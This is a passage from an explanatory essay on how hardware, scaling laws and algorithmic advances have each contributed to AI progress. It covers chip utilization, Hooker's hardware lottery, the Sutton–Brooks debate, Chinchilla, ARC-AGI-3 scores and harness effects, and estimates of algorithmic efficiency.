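Utilization also depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Chips do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits, and *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of training with 4-bit numbers by the peak for 16-bit ones, so utilization can exceed 100%. Comparisons between reports are therefore rough, and a small difference between two of them may mean nothing.

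Comparisons within a single project are more reliable. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports on five Romanian language models trained on the same four H100 chips. The smallest, with 160 million parameters, processed 664,000 tokens per second but used only 12.4% of the chips' peak computing capacity. The largest, with 6 billion, processed 45,000 tokens per second. Utilization was highest for the mid-sized models and fell again at 6 billion parameters, so how efficiently the chips were used depended on the network being trained.

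### How much better use can add

Since so much of the rated speed goes unused, programmers can gain a great deal without new hardware. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, showed this by multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns on one computer with 18 processor cores. They started with a few lines of Python, a popular language that is easy to write but slow to run, and improved the program in steps:

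| Version of the program | Running time | Speed relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | About 7 hours | 1 |
| The same method in Java | 40 minutes | 11 |
| The same method in C | 9 minutes | 47 |
| Work divided among all the cores | 70 seconds | 366 |
| Matrices cut into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,700 |
| Instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 23,000 |
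| The same kind of instructions, chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 62,800 |

Java and C are faster because the computer spends less time interpreting each instruction. Dividing the work among 18 cores then made the program only about 8 times as fast, because the cores were waiting for memory. Cutting the matrices into blocks gave another 18-fold gain, because each core could reuse the numbers it had already fetched. The last two steps used circuits that apply one instruction to several numbers at once.

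The final version still reached only about 40% of the computer's peak. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, a 62,800-fold gain from hardware alone would take about 32 years. But the example exaggerates what most programmers could gain. Matrix multiplication is exceptionally regular, and anyone who needed it would call a ready-made library that already runs about as fast as the final version. AI developers have used such libraries for years, so they could not get a 60,000-fold gain by rewriting their matrix multiplications.

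The remaining gains in training are smaller. *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026) deals with attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the same text. Training texts vary greatly in length, and the work grows with the square of the length, so one chip may still be processing a long text after others have finished. On 128 chips, four successive improvements raised chip utilization during attention from 29% to 75% when the model computes predictions and from 37% to 74% when it computes corrections.

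Attention therefore ran at least twice as fast on the same hardware. A whole training run would speed up by less, because attention is only part of the computation (Amdahl's law). If attention took 30% of the training time, doubling its speed would make the whole run about 18% faster.

The problem also grew with the number of chips. With 16 chips, the new method and two older ones performed about equally well. With more, one older method used each chip less efficiently, and the other divided the work too unevenly. A programmer who can use 16 chips well may have to solve the problem again for 128.

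### How neural networks and graphics chips came to fit

Neural networks fit today's chips well, but that match took decades to achieve. By the 1980s, researchers were arguing that neural networks needed massively parallel hardware because the brain is massively parallel. But the computer scientist Sara Hooker recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that the parallel machines of that decade were poorly suited to neural networks. She lists the Connection Machine and Japan's fifth generation computers among those that favoured logic programming, in which a program reasons from explicit facts and rules. The Connection Machine's manufacturer went bankrupt after its initial military funding ran out.

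Besides being a poor fit for the job, the Connection Machine was slow by later standards. It could train a neural network, as Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg had shown by 1987. But on a simple test that adds up a long series of numbers, a Connection Machine with 32,000 processors managed about 850 million FLOP per second. A gaming graphics card from 2016 was nearly 1,300 times as fast.

Engineers developed graphics chips, or GPUs, to draw images, which means doing the same short calculation for many points at once. Computer games created a mass market for them, so they were cheap. A layer of a neural network needs similar work, because each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and adds up the results. The neurons in a layer can all be computed at the same time, since none depends on another's result. If the network processes many examples together, the weighted sums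 for the whole layer become one large matrix multiplication.

Several groups trained neural networks on graphics chips during the 2000s. The method became famous in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two GTX 580 gaming cards. The network was too large for one card's memory, so they put half of it on each. To keep communication between the cards from slowing them down, they designed the network so that the halves exchanged data only at certain layers.

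Two experiments that Hooker cites show how much the choice of chip mattered. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 cores of ordinary processors to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with what Hooker describes as two processor cores and four graphics chips. That description seems to cover only one of the three machines the group reported using, but even a dozen graphics chips is far fewer than 16,000 cores.

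Chip designers then began to adapt their products to neural networks. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, in use since 2015, has a grid of 65,536 units that multiply and add every clock cycle. It is excellent at matrix multiplication but far less useful for most other computations.

Network designers were adapting as well. Until 2017, the usual networks for language were recurrent. A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read:

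hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The new summary hₜ depends on the previous one and on the current token xₜ, so training on a text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps, one after another. Engineers can use more of a chip's capacity by training on many texts at once, but each text still needs the same number of sequential steps.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, has no such chain running along the text. At each layer, attention connects every token directly to the earlier ones. Because the training text is already complete, a chip can process all 1,000 positions at the same time, and a network with 24 layers needs 24 main steps in sequence instead of 1,000. Attention has to process about 500,000 pairs of tokens, which would be a serious drawback on a serial machine, but on a graphics chip these extra calculations are mostly large matrix multiplications. The advantage applies to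 training. When a transformer writes new text, it still produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the usual training method, backpropagation, by the 1980s, and combined it with networks for recognising images in 1989. Most of the field did not accept deep networks as promising until more than two decades later. She attributes the delay largely to ordinary processors, which repeatedly had to wait for memory when multiplying matrices.

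Over the same period, she argues, rule-based AI benefited from the languages LISP and Prolog, which made logical rules easy to write. People building neural networks had to use less convenient languages. Suitable software for neural networks became widely available only in the 2000s.

Hooker's account of the delay is persuasive, but other things were missing besides hardware. The 2012 network learned from more than a million labelled photographs, a collection that did not exist in the 1990s, and it used training techniques that researchers had improved since then. Hooker accepts that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once, which makes it hard to say how much of the delay to blame on hardware. Small neural networks also did useful work before graphics chips were available. Moravec reported that the best character-recognition programs of 1998 learned everything from examples, on ordinary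 computers.

Her account may describe a shortage of computing power as much as a bad match. If ordinary processors had kept getting faster at the old rate, they would eventually have trained the same networks. Graphics chips made this possible sooner by speeding up one kind of calculation.

A better test would be an idea that is losing now. Hooker's example is the capsule network, a design for recognising objects that was meant to cope better with rotation and with the way parts make up a whole. In 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that the unusual operations involved in training one run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but extremely slowly on graphics chips and Tensor Processing Units, which are built around matrix multiplication. The available hardware therefore made the idea slow to test. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have beaten conventional ones on hardware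 that suited them, and Hooker takes no position. She acknowledges that researchers can hardly ever observe how an idea would have done on different machines.

Looking only at ideas that succeeded late makes bad luck with hardware seem more common than it was. Neural networks are memorable because they eventually succeeded. Many other ideas of the 1980s were also slow on the machines of the day but would have failed on any machine, and few people write about them.

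The word "lottery" is also partly misleading, because physics explains some of the advantages that hardware gives to certain designs. Reading from even a small memory next to the processor can take about 200 times as much energy as adding two whole numbers, so any electronic computer will run more efficiently on designs that do a lot of work with each number they fetch. If machines can improve only by becoming more parallel, being easy to run in parallel is also a real merit in a design. But chipmakers favoured matrix multiplication over, say, the operations in a capsule network because of market demand, first for games and then for neural networks, and not because of physics.

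Researchers can sometimes redesign an idea to run well on parallel chips. If a recurrent network's summary changes only by scaling and adding, a chip can combine the steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which reduces 1,000 sequential steps to about 10 rounds. Several groups have built recurrent language models this way. The transformer succeeded partly because it runs fast on parallel chips, but later measurements indicate that it also learns more from the same amount of computation at large scale.

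Hooker's weaker claim, that hardware affects which ideas researchers can practically test, is well supported. Developing a new chip typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, according to a 2019 estimate she cites, so manufacturers design for programs that already have customers. Researchers usually have to test unproven ideas on chips designed for competing approaches. The evidence does not show that hardware often keeps better ideas from succeeding in the long run.

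### Cheap hardware for some designs

The hardware argument relies on the price of a certain number of operations per second, which assumes a program that can keep the hardware busy. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for matching a brain also assumed adequate memory and communication. At the 21% utilization reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, reaching 10¹⁵ FLOP per second takes about five computers rated at that speed. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Epoch AI found, it takes about six years to fall fivefold and make up the difference.

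Some useful programs fit the hardware much worse. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) examines systems for recommending videos and products. These systems look up stored values in huge tables and do relatively little arithmetic with them. One standard design, trained on six A800 chips, used only 1.43% of their peak speed. A human-level design that fitted the hardware as badly would need chips rated at 70 times the speed it actually used, and the same fall in prices would take about 15 years to make up for it. The project responded with an automated search for designs that use more of the chips' peak speed, not just designs that need fewer operations.

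Even a design that trains efficiently may be inefficient when it runs for one person. A transformer writing a single text has to read all its parameters from memory for each token. With 16-bit parameters, it does about one operation per byte read, and the chip in the roofline example would run at 0.3% of its peak. Companies avoid this by serving many users together, so that each parameter read from memory is used for all of them. Moravec's robot could not do this, because its $1,000 computer would run only one mind.

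Bostrom expected brain-like computation to divide easily among many moderately fast processors. He was right about the neural networks that came to dominate AI, though researchers had also chosen and adapted those networks to divide easily. His expectation may not hold for whatever a human-level system still needs. If the missing part is a long chain of dependent steps, or a memory that the system searches unpredictably, adding more of today's chips will provide far less speed than they are rated for.

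## What training large neural networks did to the argument

During the 2010s researchers found that neural networks could use almost as much parallel hardware as anyone could buy, and that larger networks trained on more data kept working better. This was the first large test of the claim that cheap computation makes the design problem easier. Optimists and sceptics both saw support in the results, because the gains came from enormous amounts of computation and from people's decisions about how to use it.

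### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

He thought researchers kept missing this because their projects are short. The available computers hardly change during a typical project, so the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the task. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and soon afterwards a general method running on much faster machines overtakes the specialised one. Sutton described the same sequence in four fields:

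- In chess, programs built around human understanding of the game lost out to the deep search that beat Kasparov in 1997.
- In Go, the same thing happened twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract in a 1970s contest sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Neural networks later relied on human knowledge even less.
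- In computer vision, researchers wrote detectors for edges and simple shapes, then discarded them for networks that learn their own.

Search and learning were the two methods that seemed to keep improving however much computation they were given. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only methods of discovery and leave out what people had already discovered. He thought human ideas about space, objects and other minds were too complex for anyone to write down.

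Moravec had seen learned programs replace hand-written ones in the 1990s, and Sutton turned that observation into advice. He also disagreed with McCarthy about chess, since he thought programmers who replaced understanding with computation had found the approach that wins.

Chess is a less pure example of Sutton's lesson than he suggested. Deep Blue's designers gave it about 8,000 hand-chosen features for judging positions, and grandmasters helped prepare its openings. DeepMind's AlphaZero fits the lesson better. In 2017 it learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, using 5,000 of Google's chips to generate the games. It then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

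### Brooks's reply

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that people were still supplying intelligence to these systems, only in a different place. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard program for recognising images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object stays the same wherever it appears in a picture. Brooks expected that a network that had to learn this would need more computation "by many orders of magnitude". People also had to choose an architecture for most problems, work out a training procedure, and collect and label the examples.

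Brooks had practical objections too. Some networks learned from billions of examples when a person might need a handful, and only very large companies could afford to train them. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a brain uses 20. Moore's law was slowing, and the specialised chips that engineers designed to compensate required more human ingenuity. He wanted researchers to count everything that went into a solution, including all the human work.

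The two men disagree about less than the titles of their essays suggest. Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, read Brooks as denying that these successes were ever pure search and learning, but Sutton had not said they were. Somebody has to invent the learning method, and Sutton thought researchers should be doing that. As computation gets cheaper, Sutton expects knowledge of a particular task to become a hindrance, while Brooks expects it to remain worthwhile because learning everything from examples wastes data, energy and money. They also measure success differently, since Sutton compares how well the finished programs perform and Brooks asks what it took to make them.

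In 2020 Google researchers in effect tested Brooks's main example. They cut pictures into small squares and trained a transformer on them, leaving it to learn almost everything about how the squares relate. With about 1.3 million training images, it did worse than convolutional networks of similar size. With about 300 million, it did slightly better than the best of them and took less computation to train. Brooks was therefore right that built-in structure helps when examples are scarce, but wrong about how much computation it takes to learn that structure at large scale. The transformer was also a human design, and it suits parallel chips.

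If Sutton is right, researchers need only a few general methods, so the design problem is smaller than it looked to people who expected to write down common sense fact by fact. His essay gives no reason to think that researchers already have all of these methods.

### Predicting error from size and data

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformer language models of many sizes and found that the error fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, text or computation, in some cases over more than seven powers of ten. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference by comparison. A formula fitted to such curves is called a scaling law.

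Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known version in 2022, based on more than 400 training runs:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of a text. A loss of 2 means that it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The DeepMind group estimated it at 1.69.
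- N is the number of parameters, and a and α are constants that describe how much a larger network helps. Their fitted values were 406.4 and 0.34.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text, and b and β are the corresponding constants for data, 410.7 and 0.28.

The second term is the loss from having too small a network, and halving it takes nearly 8 times as many parameters. The third is the loss from having too little text, and halving it takes about 12 times as many tokens. Each further improvement therefore takes much more computation than the last. But a developer can fit the formula to small runs and estimate how well a large one will do before paying for it. Moravec and Kurzweil could project how much computation a dollar would buy, but they had no formula for predicting performance from computation.

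A scaling law holds only for the kind of network and text that researchers used to fit it. It predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly the model guesses text, and nobody has established whether any level of loss would correspond to human-level intelligence.

### How Chinchilla got more from the same compute

Training compute is proportional to N × D, the size of the network times the amount of training text, so a developer with a fixed budget must use less text to train a larger network. Based on their measurements, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with 10 times the compute to make the network about 5.5 times as large and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and trained very large networks on comparatively little text.

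The DeepMind group concluded that the network and the text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for 10 times the compute. That works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind had used for an earlier one called Gopher:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
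| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Loss according to the formula | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects | 60% | 67.6% |

Chinchilla performed better than Gopher despite being a quarter of the size, and it also needed much less compute to run. The two models had nearly the same architecture, so the gain came almost entirely from dividing the training compute differently between model size and training data.

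The formula also gives an idea of how much hardware this choice was worth. With Gopher's 300 billion tokens, the third term is 0.25, so even an infinitely large network would have a loss of about 1.94, slightly worse than Chinchilla's. But this result depends on the exact constants. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI recovered much of the data from the DeepMind group's charts and fitted the formula again. With their constants, a network of about 2.2 trillion parameters trained on Gopher's text could have matched Chinchilla, using nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute.

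A better understanding of training took the place of a great deal of hardware, as McCarthy would have expected. But the DeepMind group gained that understanding by training more than 400 networks, which they could do only because computation was plentiful. Moravec thought faster machines would help researchers find better programs in this way.

### From larger networks to longer reasoning

Developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio closely. It gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users can save money by training a small network on more data than the ratio specifies. In 2024 Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 1,900 per parameter.

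A bigger change was to spend more computation on each answer. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of machine intelligence, describes this history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). From 2019 to 2024, most AI developers relied on scaling up pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers had found in 2022 that models solve more problems if they write out intermediate steps. OpenAI then trained its o1 model, released in 2024, to reason at length before answering, which takes extra computation called test-time compute.

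One of the foundation's tests shows how much this mattered. François Chollet, an AI researcher who later co-founded ARC Prize, designed ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Years of larger pretraining runs barely raised scores, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and with 172 times as much computation it reached 87.5%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly in March 2026.

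Sutton's supporters can say that reasoning models are another general method that turns computation into performance, while sceptics can say that pretraining had stalled on these puzzles until somebody had a new idea. Both descriptions are accurate. People who disagree about whether "scaling" will be enough often disagree mainly about whether a change like this one counts as scaling.

### Whether present methods are enough

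Ilya Sutskever helped build the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and those from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He expected a hundred times more computation to make a difference, but not to transform what AI can do.

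Sutskever was most worried that models generalise much worse than people. They can do very well on a difficult test and then repeat a simple mistake in ordinary work, and they need far more practice than a person to learn a skill. He also doubted that the next idea would need the largest computers. The 2012 network ran on two graphics cards, and the first transformers took a few dozen chips. Many researchers had access to hardware on that scale, so computation did not decide which of them found each idea. Large machines mattered later, when developers wanted to know how much these ideas could achieve at larger scale.

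In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton himself questioned whether language models are an example of his lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation and human knowledge, and the supply of human text is limited. They learn what a person would say, whereas Sutton wants a system that acts and learns from the results for as long as it runs. He expected such systems to overtake language models, which would then be another case of researchers relying too heavily on human knowledge.

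Developers have since moved closer to what Sutton described by using reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as making a program pass its tests. But these models are first trained on human text, and most stop learning after release, so they are still far from what he described.

Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks in the 1980s, goes further and says language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He compares what a model reads with what a child sees. A large model trains on about 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and at LeCun's estimate of 2 million bytes per second, the child's eyes have sent the brain about the same amount of data. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical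 world. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because visual input is extremely repetitive and people born blind become just as intelligent with little or none of it. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models, which learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings.

On the other side, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a view he wrote down in 2017, which he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. On this view, clever techniques matter little compared with a few factors, including the amount of computation, the amount and quality of data, the length of training, and a training goal that keeps working at larger scale. He said reinforcement learning now brings the same kind of steady gains that pretraining did.

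Amodei's list includes a good deal of design, since someone has to choose the data and the training goal. He differs from Sutskever in expecting known kinds of training goal to be enough. The main evidence for his view is that over the past decade models repeatedly learned to do things critics had said were out of reach. The evidence for Sutskever's view is that models still need far more experience than people do. This matters because developers cannot supply that experience for every important task, since for many kinds of work they have no automatic way of checking the answers.

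### A test meant to require new capabilities

ARC Prize released its third test, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026, which bears directly on how well models learn something unfamiliar. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report by the test's makers, had said in January that the test would require "new AI capabilities", including exploration, planning and memory. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, attributed the low scores on a preview version to a lack of autonomous learning.

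The test consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt.

A player who finishes a level gets a score based on the number of actions it took:

level score = (human actions ÷ player's actions)²

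The human figure is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who completed that level. If it is 10 and a model takes 20 actions, the model scores 25%. If the model takes 100, it scores 1%, so trying things at random scores almost nothing. Later levels count for more, and the credit for beating people is capped. The main results come from 55 games that the foundation keeps off the internet.

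No model reached 1% at the release. Scores then rose quickly, as figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show:

| Model | Developer | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | By July 2026 | 7.8% |
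| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 24 July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | 62.7% |

Because of how the test is scored, 62.7% does not mean that a typical person would beat Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the test's 25 public games, which are easier.

Cheaper chips can explain very little of this rise. The first and last results are less than six months apart, and if the price of computation halves every two and a half years, it falls by only about 12% in that time. Nearly all of the improvement must have come from larger budgets or better methods. OpenAI has not published enough to show how much each contributed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research and big bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Jensen Huang, the head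 of the chipmaker Nvidia, emphasised the hardware, saying that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of his company's Grace Blackwell units, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*.

Another possibility is that developers trained their models on games like these. ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' correct colour code in its reasoning, although ARC Prize never mentioned the code in its instructions. The hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 differ from the public ones, which makes such preparation less useful but does not rule it out.

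### One model with two scores

Astra has a second score on the same hidden games, 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* defines a harness as the software around a model that controls its tools, what it remembers between requests, and how it handles its context (the text it can see).

A language model needs a harness because it retains nothing from one request to the next. When the model plays a game, the harness sends it a description of the screen and some record of what has happened. The model chooses an action, and the harness carries it out and sends a new request. If the harness leaves something out of the record, the model has to work it out again.

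ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, which OpenAI calls compaction.

When OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July, it found that the foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. Sol therefore had to keep working out the game again while losing track of its earlier moves. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

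For Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
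| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Better memory raised the score more than extra reasoning did. TNW pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting. The gain came from design, since the trained network was identical and the better result took less computation.

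But the harness doesn't explain the whole result. Much the same features took Sol to only 38.3%, on easier games. A good memory seems to help a model in proportion to what it can learn and write down. The fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, with which Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Many early reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and so failed to separate the improvement in the model from the improvement in its memory.

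A more elaborate harness does not always help either. Before the release, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game. The harness evidently contained a strategy that suited some games and not others. In a later contest for outside programmers, ARC Prize (2026) found that one winning entry had its best run with all its extra machinery switched off.

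More general additions have done better. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to a system its engineers had built to speed up programs on graphics chips. The system has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the model gets stuck. Using it, the model finished all 183 levels of the public games with a perfect score. NVIDIA warned against comparing this directly with the model's 30% on the hidden games, because the games, the settings and much else differed.

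ARC Prize originally left such harnesses off its official leaderboard because it held that a generally intelligent system should not need people to prepare it for each new task. The foundation now publishes Astra's scores both with and without a harness. The adapter contains no advice about games, so providing it is more like giving a person a notebook than explaining the rules. Brooks could point out that people designed the adapter, and Sutton could answer that a general memory is the kind of thing he wanted people to build. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the most general ideas from harnesses will be built into the models, as writing out intermediate steps was with o1.

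### How the sceptics have responded

Chollet had been among the strongest critics of relying on language models. Afifi-Sabet, in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, recalls a podcast interview in which Chollet called them a dead end for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. He also said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, still argued that large-scale pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation.

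When the test came out, he also said that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, as Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported. He can still say that pretraining alone was not enough, because Astra's developers also used reinforcement learning. But he underestimated how quickly language model developers would get past the obstacle he had identified.

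With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This also contradicted his foundation's researchers, who had expected even an AI system that could finish the games to need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. The result weakens Brooks's complaint about the number of examples, at least for games like these, although Astra needed a vast amount of training before it saw the first game. People still do much better on Brooks's other test, total cost. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they finished, while Astra's best run cost about $340 per game.

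The foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most of the world, the foundation's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and always respond to the same action in the same way. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age (*OpenAI says the AGI era is here*) that the test measures one specific part of general intelligence and that there will probably never be a single test for all of it.

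Results on other tests also suggest that Astra's improvement was uneven. TNW reported that Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, in the first tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which cover knowledge, coding and reading. The firm then rebuilt its index with harder tasks. Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, nevertheless said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Huang agreed that AGI had arrived. If they are right, the design problem is already solved for some definition of human-level intelligence, but neither gave a definition that an outsider could check.

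The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the result partly as support for his own view. He has argued for years that neural networks need symbolic world models, which represent objects and rules explicitly. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for the objects in each game and the effects of its actions. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "extraordinarily vindicating". But nobody at OpenAI is known to have programmed the notation by hand. If Astra learned to invent it during training, then Marcus was right that an intelligent system needs symbolic models, but the way to get them is through training, as Sutton argued.

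Marcus said the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. LeCun has not changed his view either. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy reported that he still did not expect language models to lead to human intelligence.

Marcus has at least offered a test with a deadline. At the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality scientific discovery. According to Diario TI, Marcus estimated three days after Astra's release that it might be able to do one or two of the ten.

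## Measuring what hardware and algorithms each contributed

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of more compute and better methods for systems older than Astra. They fix a level of performance, find the least training compute any system needed to reach it each year, and count the decline as algorithmic progress.

### Matching AlexNet with less computation

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI applied this method to image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their fixed level was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. They trained later networks on the same pictures and recorded how much computation each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed one forty-fourth as much as AlexNet.

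If AlexNet's training counts as 1,000 units of computation, the 2019 network needed about 23. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, or one roughly every 15 months, for about a 1.7-fold improvement each year. If computing power per dollar had doubled every two years, it would have risen only 11-fold over the same period, so better algorithms saved more than cheaper chips did.

The answer depends on how researchers measure it, even for one contest. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet networks instead of following one level of accuracy. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed halved every 9 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

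### Chess programs on old and new machines

Katja Grace had already compared a wider range of fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. She looked at logic problems, games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimisation problems, and machine learning. In many of these areas, the gains from better algorithms were between 50% and about 100% as large as the gains from better hardware. She warned that some of her examples were well known because software had improved so much on them.

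The ratings of chess programs had risen by about 50 points a year for four decades, and Grace roughly estimated that hardware accounted for about half of the gain. Chess also allows a more direct test, because researchers can run the same program at different speeds. Around 1980 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had copies of his program Belle play each other, with some copies looking further ahead. Each extra half-move took several times as much computation and added very roughly 200 points, with smaller gains at greater depths. An old program therefore gets stronger on a faster machine, but each further gain takes a much bigger increase in speed.

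Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, ran Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016, at the speeds of older computers. Its rating was about 3,400 on modern hardware and about 3,000 at the speed of a 1997 home computer, still well above Kasparov's level. Hippke estimated that it could have matched Kasparov on an ordinary computer from 1994, three years before IBM did so with Deep Blue's specialised chips.

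Dividing the credit takes all four combinations of old and new. Suppose that the best home program of 1997 had a rating of 2,500 on the computers of its day and would reach 2,700 on a modern one:

| | 1997 computer | Modern computer |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 program (assumed ratings) | 2,500 | 2,700 |
| Stockfish 8 | 3,000 | 3,400 |

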